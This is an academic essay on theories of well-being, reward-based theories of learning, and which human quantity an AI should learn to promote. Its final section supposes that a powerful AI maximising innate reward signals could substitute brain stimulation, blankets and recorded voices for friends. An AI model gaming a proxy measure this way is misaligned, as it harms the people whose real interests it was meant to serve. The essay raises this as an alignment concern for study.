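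Desires can also adapt to deprivation. A girl who grows up where no woman goes to school may never want to read, and the actual form seems to imply that illiteracy is no loss to her. A defender can reply that she loses the fulfilment she would otherwise have had. Suppose her desires have a total strength of 10 and are all fulfilled. With an education, her desires would have had a total strength of 100, with 60 fulfilled and 40 frustrated. Subtracting the frustrated from the fulfilled gives 20, which is more than 10, so she would have been better off educated. But if only 50 had been fulfilled, the result would be 0, and the defender would have to say that she was better off unable to read. Many people would still think she had missed something. The idealised form implies that she has, provided that she would want to read if she knew what reading was like.

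Some people feel compelled to do things they don't seem to want to do in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes merely being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only attraction matters to welfare. The man's urge to turn on radios would therefore not count, nor would the craving of an addict who finds nothing appealing in the drug.

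The preference-satisfaction view doesn't exclude someone who is truly fascinated by counting blades of grass. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* says it is intuitively clear that fulfilling this desire would be no benefit in itself. A defender of the view can accept that it would be a benefit, which sounds less odd if the person is as absorbed in counting grass as other people are in cricket.

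Desires about distant strangers are harder to deal with because there may be nothing wrong with them. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and years later she recovers without his knowing. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, calls this the scope problem, because the theory implies that too many things are good for a person.

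One solution, which Mariqueo Russell describes as a restricted theory, is to count only some of people's actual desires. The theory could count only desires about a person's own life. That rules out the stranger case, but it may also rule out a mother's desire for her son to recover, which many people would consider central to how well her life goes. Another option is to count a satisfied desire only if the person knows it has been satisfied. This also rules out the stranger case, and it still counts the mother's desire as long as she learns of her son's recovery. But it makes welfare depend partly on what is in people's minds, which is what made the experience machine a problem for hedonists.

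### Desire as what the brain treats as a reward

Heathwood's answer to compulsive desires relies on a difference between real attraction and a mere disposition to act. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly have a theory of what that difference might be in the brain, which Pober (2024) describes in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* before proposing a change to it. Schroeder and Arpaly start with the job that desires do, mainly motivating intentional action, and look for the brain system that does it. They think it is the system that learns from reward. In their theory, desiring something for its own sake means that this system treats it as a reward, so that getting it can trigger reinforcement learning.

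Their example is a beginner, Juan, dancing with a more experienced partner. He steps back at the right moment and she smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, the smile has acted as a reward. He may want the smile only as a sign of her approval, in which case he desires her approval for its own sake. He still has this desire when he is asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organised. Schroeder compares a desire to a light bulb, which remains wired to its switch when it is off.

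On this theory, Quinn's man has no desire to turn on radios, since nothing in his case suggests that his brain treats turning them on as a reward. Pober notes that the case would be harder to explain away if the man's brain did.

Pober's first doubt about Arpaly and Schroeder's theory concerns people who are wrong about what they will like. Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. When he buys one as an adult, his mouth waters, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If desires depend on what the brain treats as a reward once it is received, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that each wanted a certain taste and had a false belief about which food would provide it. Pober accepts that the theory can survive such cases this way, but the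 natural description is surely that Homer wanted the chocolate and it disappointed him.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move people to act before they get what they want, whereas the signal that registers a reward comes afterwards. Pober therefore identifies desire with the brain's expectation of reward. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this view because an expectation, unlike a desire, can be true or false. Pober replies that a desire already involves a representation of the thing desired, and sees no reason why it shouldn't also represent that thing as rewarding.

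The two versions have different implications for addiction. Addicts' brains seem to keep overestimating how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as an error in prediction that leaves the addict's desires unchanged, so they think addiction can reduce a person's responsibility. If desires are predictions, as Pober thinks, the addict does desire the drug. A preference theorist who adopted Pober's version would need another reason to deny that taking it benefits the addict.

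Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, argues that learning theory reveals the nature of reward, that a reward is getting something one desires, and that learning theory therefore reveals the nature of desire. The argument works only if "reward" means the same thing throughout, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that it does. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people earn or consciously work for, whereas in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour.

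The reviewer also objects to Schroeder's account of hunger. Since the desire for food comes and goes, Schroeder treats it as a means to satisfying a constant desire to keep quantities such as blood sugar near their set points. But a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll hardly wants it as a means to stable blood sugar, even though the set point may explain why the roll is rewarding.

Even if the reward theory of desire is correct, it doesn't identify which rewards are innate, because it applies to anything the system treats as a reward, including things a person has learned to want for their own sake. Sripada's football fan desires a win for the Detroit Lions as genuinely as a newborn desires milk. A complete list of an adult's intrinsic desires would therefore include both innate and acquired rewards without distinguishing them. For newborns, the theory equates what they find innately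 rewarding with what they desire for its own sake, so researchers would have to run the same experiments to identify either.

### Lists of things that are good for people

Parfit gave objective list theory its name in 1984. In later work, Fletcher collected the goods that such theories include, and Butlin sorts them into three groups:

- experiential goods: pleasure, happiness and aesthetic experience;
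- social goods: friendship and virtue;
- perfectionist goods, which involve using or developing human abilities: knowledge, achievement, the development of abilities, rational activity, and excellence in play, work and agency.

Fletcher's own list is shorter: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He leaves out knowledge because he thinks including it would count the same benefit twice. In his view, when knowing something is good for a person, the benefit comes from reaching an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue.

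Fletcher also argues that hedonism is really an objective list with one item. Suppose a monk avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels some anyway, hedonists have to say it is good for him, although he doesn't want it. Preference satisfaction theory is different because it explains what makes things good for people without listing the things themselves. Fletcher likens this to the difference between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them.

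A common objection to objective lists is that they may count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. It would be strange to tell a woman who hates her place in society that her life is going well because she fills it. Fletcher replies that every good on his list partly consists of a favourable attitude. People can't be friends without caring about each other, or achieve something without aiming at it, so nobody could have these goods and be wholly indifferent to them.

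Critics also say that the lists are arbitrary, since it isn't clear why they should include friendship and achievement but not fame. Fletcher answers that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Hedonists can't easily explain why pleasure is good, and preference theorists can't easily explain why getting what one wants is good. This is a fair reply, but Fletcher has to leave six goods unexplained, while hedonists and preference theorists each leave only one.

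He does offer a test for the items. Imagine two people who have exactly the same goods, then give one of them more knowledge. If that person now seems better off, knowledge may belong on the list. If not, it should come off. The test relies on the judgement of the person applying it, who may have learned to value knowledge for reasons unrelated to welfare.

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to do without bare intuitions by giving five conditions that any item must meet:

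1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it are glad to have it, even if they hadn't wanted it.
3. The satisfaction lasts.
4. People who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it badly when they lose it.

Revenge doesn't meet all five of Reichlin's conditions, because the satisfaction soon fades. Reichlin thinks six goods do: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He accepts that collecting stamps can be an achievement, but not that counting blades of grass can. The conditions make the list less arbitrary, but they seem to let in too much. A warm home apparently meets all five, and few philosophers would call a home good in itself. Reichlin needs another condition to separate what is good in itself from what is merely useful.

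Philosophers' lists overlap about as much as psychologists' do. Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples, and Hooker's examples are nearly the same. Friendship and achievement appear on both of these lists and on Fletcher's and Reichlin's. Fletcher also includes pleasure and virtue, but Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs and leaves out virtue.

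### What philosophers and the public think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers which theory of well-being they accepted or leaned towards. About 970 answered this question.

| Theory | Chose it, alone or with others | Chose only this |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |

A further 20.1% gave some other answer. The result is striking because several writers whom Heathwood quotes, the latest from 2008, had called the desire theory dominant. That may have been true among economists. But only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey, most of them worked in the analytic tradition, and the well-being question was optional for most of them. The figures also don't show that half of philosophers agree about welfare, because those who accept an objective list may have different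 lists in mind.

Philosophers' lists rarely include weights. Fletcher, for instance, leaves open whether his goods count equally. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues have used a survey to try to estimate weights. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they listed 136 aspects of well-being drawn from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options, each better in some respects and worse in others. If people usually give up some of one aspect to get a little more of another, the second has the greater weight.

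Aspects related to family, health, security, moral values and freedom ranked near the top, together with happiness and life satisfaction. So people seem to want happiness a great deal, but they want other things too. An earlier survey by the same group, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), supports this. One question offered a job with a higher salary and less sleep or a job with a lower salary and more sleep. People mostly chose the option they expected to make them happier, but considerations such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life and social status helped to explain systematic exceptions.

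These weights are closer to the magnitudes in a reward function than anything on the psychologists' lists, but they are based on what American adults say they would choose. Respondents may have exaggerated how much they care about being moral, and many of the aspects overlap. The weights also apply to small changes from what people already have, so a low weight for food would show only that most respondents had enough to eat. They measure welfare directly only if some form of preference satisfaction theory is true. To a hedonist, they are evidence about what people want, which may not be what is good for them.

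### The mathematician's proof

The three theories of welfare differ on cases like this one. A mathematician spends thirty years trying to prove a theorem. She finally finds a proof, her colleagues congratulate her, and she dies happy a year later, but the proof contains an error that nobody has noticed. A second mathematician has a life that feels exactly the same from the inside, but her proof is sound.

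A hedonist would say the two lives went equally well, because they contained the same pleasures in the same amounts, and an error that never troubled anyone can't have made the first woman worse off.

A preference theorist will say that the second woman's life went better, because both women wanted to prove the theorem and only she did. If that desire had a strength of 50, it contributed 50 to her life and −50 to the first woman's. The problem about timing doesn't arise, because the first woman's proof was unsound while she wanted it to be sound. Requiring people to know that they have got what they want doesn't change which life was better, since the second woman did know. Idealising the first woman's desires doesn't help her either, because if she had known about the error, she would presumably still have wanted to prove the theorem, and would have wanted to go back to work.

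On an objective list, the first woman had pleasure, happiness and perhaps good friends, but lacked her main achievement. She also lacked knowledge, because she could not know that a faulty proof was sound. She did develop her abilities and spend thirty years in rational activity, so a list with those items would narrow the gap between the two lives by an amount that depends on the weights. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes a similar case of a woman who has happiness without well-being because her happiness rests on the false belief that her husband adores her.

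Most people probably feel that something went wrong in the first mathematician's life. A hedonist can say that they feel this because they are imagining how she would have felt if she had found out. That may be part of it, but the feeling tends to remain when people remind themselves that she never found out.

### What is good for a person and what trains her

The two mathematicians received exactly the same reward signals. The first woman never perceived the error or thought of it, so it could not affect what she learned. A reward function describes what trains a person, which can differ from what is good for her, the subject of a welfare theory. Two people can therefore have the same training even though, on two of the three welfare theories, one life went much better than the other.

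Suppose neuroscientists worked out the whole innate reward function and found that it gives 5 to a sweet taste and 3 to a friendly face. Hedonists, preference theorists and list theorists could all accept these numbers and still disagree about the mathematician. The numbers would mean only that a sweet taste has more effect than a friendly face on what an untrained person learns, not that sweets are better for people than friends.

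Agreeing on a theory of welfare, such as Reichlin's list of six goods, wouldn't establish which rewards are innate. Health is one of the six, but Reichlin points out that people in good health usually don't notice it. A person with healthy kidneys may feel nothing she could learn from, so health can be good for her without ever acting as a reward. Friendship would be equally good for people whether it is innately rewarding or they learn to value it because it brings touch and approval.

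Some rewards may also be missing from every list of goods. Haybron (2023) imagines an 82-year-old man, Andreas, who has concluded that people want love and achievement but also milkshakes and revenge, and that they don't strive only for well-being or any other single thing. If hurting an enemy is innately rewarding, as Byrnes suspects, people will learn to seek it whether or not it is good for them.

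Still, evidence about what trains people can bear on theories of welfare. Reichlin's conditions are partly predictions about learning, since they require that people who try friendship or knowledge come to value it. A good account of the reward function would help test these conditions, because it would show what people could come to value under other upbringings. It would also help interpret the case of the girl who never wanted to read. A learner whose efforts to get something always fail will gradually stop valuing it. If that is why the women around her don't want an education, their contentment is poor evidence that they would gain nothing from one.

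Theories of welfare can suggest what to look for in the reward function, but only as a starting point. Butlin compares the two by asking which goods a life full of reward would contain. He thinks it would have plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering, and that the perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing. If progress in learning is rewarding, as Schmidhuber and Oudeyer proposed, such a life would also include knowledge and new abilities. The claim about relationships depends on Butlin's assumption that high social rewards require real friends. If smiles and a warm voice were enough, a good actor could provide them, and a person could get a great deal of social reward without having any friends.

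## What the missing list means for reward-based accounts of learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists use reward to explain much of human learning, although they have no agreed list of what people find rewarding at birth. How much this matters depends on what they want reward to explain. They can explain how people revise their expectations after a surprise while assuming very little about the list, but they have to assume much more to explain all human purposes in terms of reward.

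### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

Sutton's reward hypothesis is a theory of the more ambitious kind, since it treats all goals and purposes as the maximization of expected total reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's goals would have to be like for this to be true. They treat goals as preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function can express these preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

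1. Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if someone ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, there are odds at which a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana.
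5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the first four conditions the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which is needed if each reward depends only on what has just happened.

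Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether she eats fish or meat, as long as she doesn't have the same thing for lunch and dinner. She prefers fish followed by meat to fish twice, so meat must have a higher reward than fish at dinner. But she also prefers meat followed by fish to meat twice, which requires the opposite. A reward that depends only on the current meal can't fit both preferences. It can if the situation at dinner includes what she had for lunch, because the reward can then be higher for whichever dish she hasn't eaten.

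This remedy works very generally. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for an event is then the amount by which it improves the whole history:

reward = utility of the history with the event − utility of the history without it

If a person's history so far has a utility of 40 and a good dinner raises it to 43, the dinner's reward is 3. But the person would need a complete memory of that history to calculate this, so it is not a plausible mechanism for a newborn.

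### Objections to a single number

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, don't reject the reward hypothesis, but they warn that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts all five conditions, perhaps without noticing. They doubt that every goal satisfies completeness. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, and it is hard to say how to measure a walk on the beach and breakfast on the same scale. Hadi reports a similar example from the psychologist Alison Gopnik in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, a summary of a discussion with Abel. The painter Gauguin had obligations to his family and a drive to make art, and perhaps no single scale could rank them.

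Another participant, Michael DeWeese, replied that brains do have a common currency, roughly dopamine, and use it for things as different as apples and walks on the beach. Even if he is wrong about adults, the objection only slightly weakens the idea of an innate reward function, because a baby can learn from hunger and warmth without being able to compare justice with happiness.

Abel and colleagues also point out that some attitudes to risk violate independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so by independence the preference should stay the same.

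Bowling and colleagues answer that irrational choices don't refute the hypothesis, because a person's goal is different from what they do to pursue it. This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on people. If researchers can attribute any choice that doesn't fit the hypothesis to irrationality, they face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a person's rewards from their mistakes.

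Other critics propose using several rewards at once. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have separate drives, and that one nutrient can involve several signals. Salt, for example, affects taste receptors, gut signals and detectors that monitor the blood. They also note that maximizing a weighted sum of objectives can't always find the best compromise.

Suppose a student wants both food and company this evening. Eating alone would give her 10 units of food and no company, visiting a friend would give her 10 units of company and no food, and sharing snacks with a neighbour would give her 4 of each. She prefers the snacks because she doesn't want to go without either. If the weights on food and company add up to 1, the snacks always score 4 and one of the other options scores at least 5, so the snacks never score highest under any weighting.

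Maximizing a single number can still select them if that number isn't a weighted sum. If the reward is the smaller of the two amounts, the options score 0, 0 and 4. Having many drives therefore doesn't rule out a single reward, as long as a fixed rule combines them.

Some preferences need more than one number. Suppose a mother would never accept any extra risk to her child's life for any amount of money, but prefers more money when the risk is the same. Her preferences violate continuity, and representing them takes two numbers, one for safety and one for money, which matters only when safety is equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple condition under which preferences need a two-part reward of this kind. It isn't clear that many people have such preferences, though, since parents accept tiny risks to their children for minor benefits,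 such as when they drive them to a birthday party.

### What a theory can explain before anyone names the rewards

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences and construct a reward function to match them. According to Hadi, Abel says that where the preferences come from is a separate question. A theory of human learning has to go in the opposite direction, from a newborn's rewards to an adult's preferences. So even if adult goals met all five conditions, the theorem would show only that some reward function fits them, not that people had learned from that function.

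The numbers also mean different things in the two uses. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. This is a sensible reading of a number written by an engineer, but a baby's reward signal is a physical event in the brain that affects learning before the baby has settled preferences for it to express.

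A theorist who may choose the reward function after seeing the behaviour can explain any behaviour. Such a theorist can say that a man who gives £10 to charity finds giving rewarding, or that he finds money rewarding if he keeps it. Vamplew and colleagues similarly criticize the suggestion that a squirrel maximizes a reward for survival. It doesn't explain how the squirrel's reward works, and an engineer couldn't use it to build a machine that behaves like a squirrel. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that Sutton and Barto themselves grant that it isn't obvious how our own reward signal is generated.

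Still, a framework can be useful before anyone has filled in every detail. Newton's second law doesn't predict a planet's path until someone specifies the force acting on it. Learning theorists can also specify a reward in advance, at least in the laboratory. Schultz and colleagues could assume that juice was rewarding to their monkeys and then make testable predictions about how the dopamine neurons would respond to the light, to the expected juice and to its absence. Nobody can do the same for a child who grows up to love mathematics, because nobody knows which basic rewards to assume.

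### Nativism

Reward is supposed to be both an innate signal and what people ultimately aim at, but a signal simple enough to be innate seems too simple to be their ultimate aim. De Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward.

Nativists identify reward with the innate signals that food, sex and bodily harm produce. De Font-Reaulx thinks much of neuroscience takes this view for granted. He accepts that it fits temporal-difference learning best, because the signals supply a stable number in response to identifiable events. His first objection, familiar from debates about psychological hedonism, is that the view makes love and science only means to these signals.

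Nativists can reasonably reply that how someone acquired an aim is different from what the aim is. In Parkinson's experiment, rats went on working for a cue when they no longer wanted the sugar that had made it valuable. A woman might similarly have come to love her daughter through innate rewards, such as touch and smiles, without loving her for the sake of those rewards.

The second objection is wireheading. Suppose ordinary life brings an average reward of 2 at each step, and pressing a button that stimulates the brain brings 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a lifetime is worth about 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 without the button and 100 with it. If people were trying to maximize the signal, the button would give them the best possible life. But people don't think it would, and de Font-Reaulx points out that they treat even compulsive scrolling through bad news as a disorder.

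Nativists can answer that someone who has never pressed a button for rewarding brain stimulation has not learned to value it. Once rats discover what the stimulation does, they often choose it over food. This supports nativism as an account of what animals learn from. But people can reason about a button they have never pressed, and many would refuse to press it even if they were sure it worked.

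A more modest nativist would say that innate signals train people but aren't what people aim at. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz similarly argues that our values aren't simply the rewards or expected values that the brain represents. Modest nativism avoids both of de Font-Reaulx's objections but addresses only half of his puzzle. It explains how people acquire their aims but leaves open whether they all ultimately aim at any one thing.

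### Goals as rewards

On the goal-based view, reward comes from achieving goals, including learned ones. Juechems and Summerfield describe a student choosing a career. If she were maximizing reward directly, she would have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. They think she instead picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and takes steps toward it, such as studying for her exams and turning down some invitations so that she can get into law school. They also cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could earn more by staying out.

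Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, give this view a formula:

reward = ω × goal achievement + (1 − ω) × outcome

Goal achievement is 1 if a person has chosen the best option available and 0 otherwise, and ω determines how much it counts. In one set of reanalysed experiments, 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the other gave 10 points 25% of the time. Other pairs had the same odds but gave only 1 point. The participants then chose between symbols from different pairs. In the most revealing test, one symbol gave 10 points 25% of the time, an average of 2.5, and the other gave 1 point 75% of the time, an average of 0.75. People chose the better symbol only 42% of the time.

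The formula can explain this. Let 10 points count as an outcome of 1 and 1 point as 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that people meet their goal whenever a symbol pays out. The average value of ω was 0.56, so a win in the low-paying pair is worth 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.60, while a win in the high-paying pair is worth 1. The symbol that paid 1 point 75% of the time has a learned value of 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the symbol that paid 10 points 25% of the time has a value of only 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so people should tend to prefer the worse symbol.

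A rival explanation is that people rescale each outcome by the best and worst outcomes available at the time. Molinaro and Collins designed a new experiment to separate the two explanations. The goal-based model fitted people's choices better, and did so again with a second group of participants. But the goal of picking the best symbol came from the task, so the experiments show that achieving a goal can act as a reward, but not how people get their goals.

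De Font-Reaulx's objection that learning a goal already requires a target applies here. Juechems and Summerfield accept that their account risks being circular, because people would choose goals for their reward, and reward would depend on progress towards goals. They suggest that basic needs lead to simple goals and these to more complex ones, and that friends and advertisers also supply some goals, but they admit that they don't know how people set their goals. Starting from basic needs avoids the circularity, but it relies on innate set points for things like food and water, so anyone who adopts this suggestion needs an innate list as much as a nativist does.

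Goals may come from a process that, like natural selection, has no target. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that evolutionary processes can plausibly operate within a living brain. If goals arose this way, a theorist would still have to explain why some survive and others disappear, and innate rewards would be an obvious candidate explanation.

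De Font-Reaulx also objects that proving a theorem and eating calories play very different roles in the mind, so it would be odd for reward to include both. The evidence on this point is more favourable to the goal-based view. Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment by McDougle and colleagues in which even abstract goals that people had encountered only once contributed to the brain signals involved in learning values.

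Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and hold that living things typically have no true reward function for researchers to discover, because what counts as rewarding depends on their current goal. A rat prefers paths that lead to food when it is hungry and paths that lead to water when it is thirsty. This example doesn't show that the rat lacks a true reward function, since a fixed function that takes hunger and thirst as inputs would produce the same behaviour.

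### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx calls his view evidentialism because it treats innate signals as evidence about what people are trying to achieve, which he calls basic value. People can't observe basic value directly.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines how much basic value each event has. The agent starts with some probability for each possible θ, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever a signal arrives, and estimates an event's value by averaging over the possibilities.

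Suppose a child thinks an unfamiliar fruit is equally likely to be good, with a basic value of 1, or bad, with a basic value of −1, so its expected value is 0. She also thinks good fruit tastes sweet 90% of the time and bad fruit 30% of the time. If the fruit tastes sweet, the probability that it is good rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Its expected value becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, and she has learned to want it. If she then finds out that someone had sprinkled sugar on it, the taste is no longer evidence about the fruit, and its expected value returns to 0.

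De Font-Reaulx treats wireheading, where a reward signal is produced by pressing a button, as a case of misleading evidence. As with an optical illusion, someone who knows where the signal came from can disregard it. People can also revise their values without any new reward signal. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

Evidentialism doesn't require people to do Bayesian calculations, because the ordinary temporal-difference rule also works if the signal is right on average about the basic value of each event. De Font-Reaulx describes a case where the signal is wrong because it responds to sugar, while basic value lies in healthy eating. If a sugary drink has a basic value of −1 but always produces a signal of 1, the learner's estimate will approach 1, and more experience will make the learner more confident in the wrong value.

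John Wentworth and David Lorell made a similar proposal in 2024. They start from how people talk about discovering what they value, as when someone says they thought they wanted something until they tried it. In their example, a person enjoys a dish, then is disgusted to learn it is made of ant larvae. On reflection, the person decides that the disgust comes from an automatic aversion to insects rather than from anything they care about, and partly discounts it. Neither nativism nor the goal-based view explains as naturally why people distrust some of their own reactions.

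### Where evidentialism puts the unknown

One worry about evidentialism is that it replaces one unknown, which events are innately rewarding, with another, what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value is whatever quantity plays the role in the mind of regulating motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximize holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy.

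This answers the charge that evidentialists must believe in objective values, but they still need the list. If the child had instead assumed that bad fruit tastes sweet 90% of the time and good fruit 30%, the same sweet taste would have lowered the fruit's expected value to −0.5. So before she learns anything, something has to make her treat sweetness as evidence that a thing is good and pain as evidence that it is bad. Like a nativist, an evidentialist has to specify which events produce innate signals, but an evidentialist also has to specify what each signal indicates.

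The comparison with perception is weakest here, because scientists can check people's visual judgments of distance with a tape measure, but no one has an independent way to measure basic value. In the sugar case, we are simply told that basic value lies in healthy eating. A real person who comes to distrust sugar presumably does so because of toothache, trusted advice or the prospect of illness, and these matter to them because of other innate signals or what they have learned from those signals. We could equally say that such a person has several innate rewards and has learned that sugar brings less of the others.

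Evidentialism makes a prediction that might distinguish it from this simpler account. If reward signals are evidence, telling people that a signal has an artificial cause should change what they learn from it. Addiction is a difficult case for this prediction, since people who know that a drug is producing their pleasure often still crave it. De Font-Reaulx could answer that illusions persist too, since the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But that person doesn't usually act as if the lines were unequal, whereas addicts often act on their cravings.

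### Findings that survive without the list

Most experiments on learning don't depend on any of these views. They require only that a particular reward works for a particular learner at the time. Researchers can study prediction errors by giving juice to thirsty monkeys, without knowing whether the monkeys also find company innately rewarding. Parkinson's experiment needed rats that liked sugar, and Molinaro and Collins's needed people who cared about doing well at a task, a concern they had almost certainly learned. The dispute over whether animals learn by predicting rewards or by looking back for their causes can also continue without a list.

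Even the small assumption that people in an experiment care about the rewards the experimenter has chosen can be wrong, as Amir and colleagues point out. A student, for example, may care more about finishing early than about earning points. Researchers can check this by offering more points and seeing whether she tries harder.

Theorists can't easily check which rewards are innate when they want to explain how people come to have the values they do. Suppose one theorist puts warmth, milk and gentle touch on the innate list and derives love of company from these, while another puts company on the list itself. Both can explain why children in ordinary families grow attached to their parents. They disagree about whether a child who got plenty of warmth, milk and touch from a machine, and hardly ever met another person, would want company. No experimenter could ethically raise a child that way,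 and learning theory can't settle the question without knowing which list is right.

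## Which human quantity an AI should learn

Some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value and then promote it. Stuart Russell proposed the best-known version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates its three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
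3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell's reason is that designers can seldom write down people's objectives completely and correctly. A machine that is uncertain about those objectives also has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out some old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that this would please its owner, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance that she needs the papers, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, and she stops it only when she needs the papers, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

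The robot can learn from its owner's behaviour how much the papers matter to her, but someone first has to decide what "matter" means. Butlin points out that people value things in several ways, any of which an AI could learn. For example, a woman who smokes a packet a day might enjoy smoking and believe it is harmless, but want to quit because she hates being dependent on anything.

| What the AI learns | What it finds in the smoker |
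|---|---|
| Her choices | She buys a packet every morning |
| Her attitudes, such as desires, intentions and judgements | She wants to quit |
| The values her brain has learned for actions and outcomes | Lighting up after coffee has a high value |
| Her dispositions to find things pleasant or rewarding | Nicotine is pleasant, and illness would be punishing |

Butlin interprets what Russell calls preferences as dispositions to choose. If a smoker intends to quit, an AI that promoted her choices would keep her supplied with cigarettes, whereas one that promoted her intentions would help her stop. Russell allows for people who choose irrationally or don't know their own preferences, but an AI can't correct for the smoker's irrationality without some idea of what she would choose if she were rational.

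### Butlin's test of the reward function

Butlin proposes testing any candidate by asking whether a life that scored highly on a measure derived from it would be good for the person living it. Since philosophers disagree about what makes a life good, he checks whether a high-scoring life would contain the goods on objective lists. He is also wary of any candidate that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

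The innate reward function does fairly well on the first check, since rewards for food, company and learning would cover many of these goods. Butlin adds that people seem to be motivated to play and to achieve goals for their own sake. If innate rewards explain this too, a high-reward life would include achievement and excellence, and so would include most of what philosophers put on their lists.

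This hope depends on the least certain rewards. Researchers have good evidence that hunger is punishing, but they haven't settled what triggers curiosity, and nobody has shown that a reward for achievement is innate.

Butlin's first doubt concerns brain stimulation. If the learning part of a person gets its reward signals from the rest of the brain, as Barto holds, an electrode could supply them too, so a life of brain stimulation could score very highly. An AI might avoid this by promoting the events that normally trigger reward, such as meals and conversations, rather than the signals themselves. But innate triggers can be crude. Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy, and an AI that promoted human triggers might provide soft blankets and recorded voices in place of friends.

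A powerful AI would make this problem worse. Butlin's hopeful picture describes how people get a lot of reward in ordinary life, where the easiest way to hear a friendly voice is to have a friend. An AI searching for the highest score might find a much easier way to produce the same reward. The test should therefore apply to the highest-scoring lives an AI could bring about, and the innate reward function would probably fail it.

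Butlin also doubts that the connection between pleasure and reward is clear. If they are the same thing, any very pleasant life scores highly, including life in Nozick's experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several. In a later talk, Butlin starts from the idea that pleasant experiences represent things as good. That seems to fit the view of pleasure as a signal, because a representation can be false, as when someone in the machine enjoys the company of friends who don't exist.

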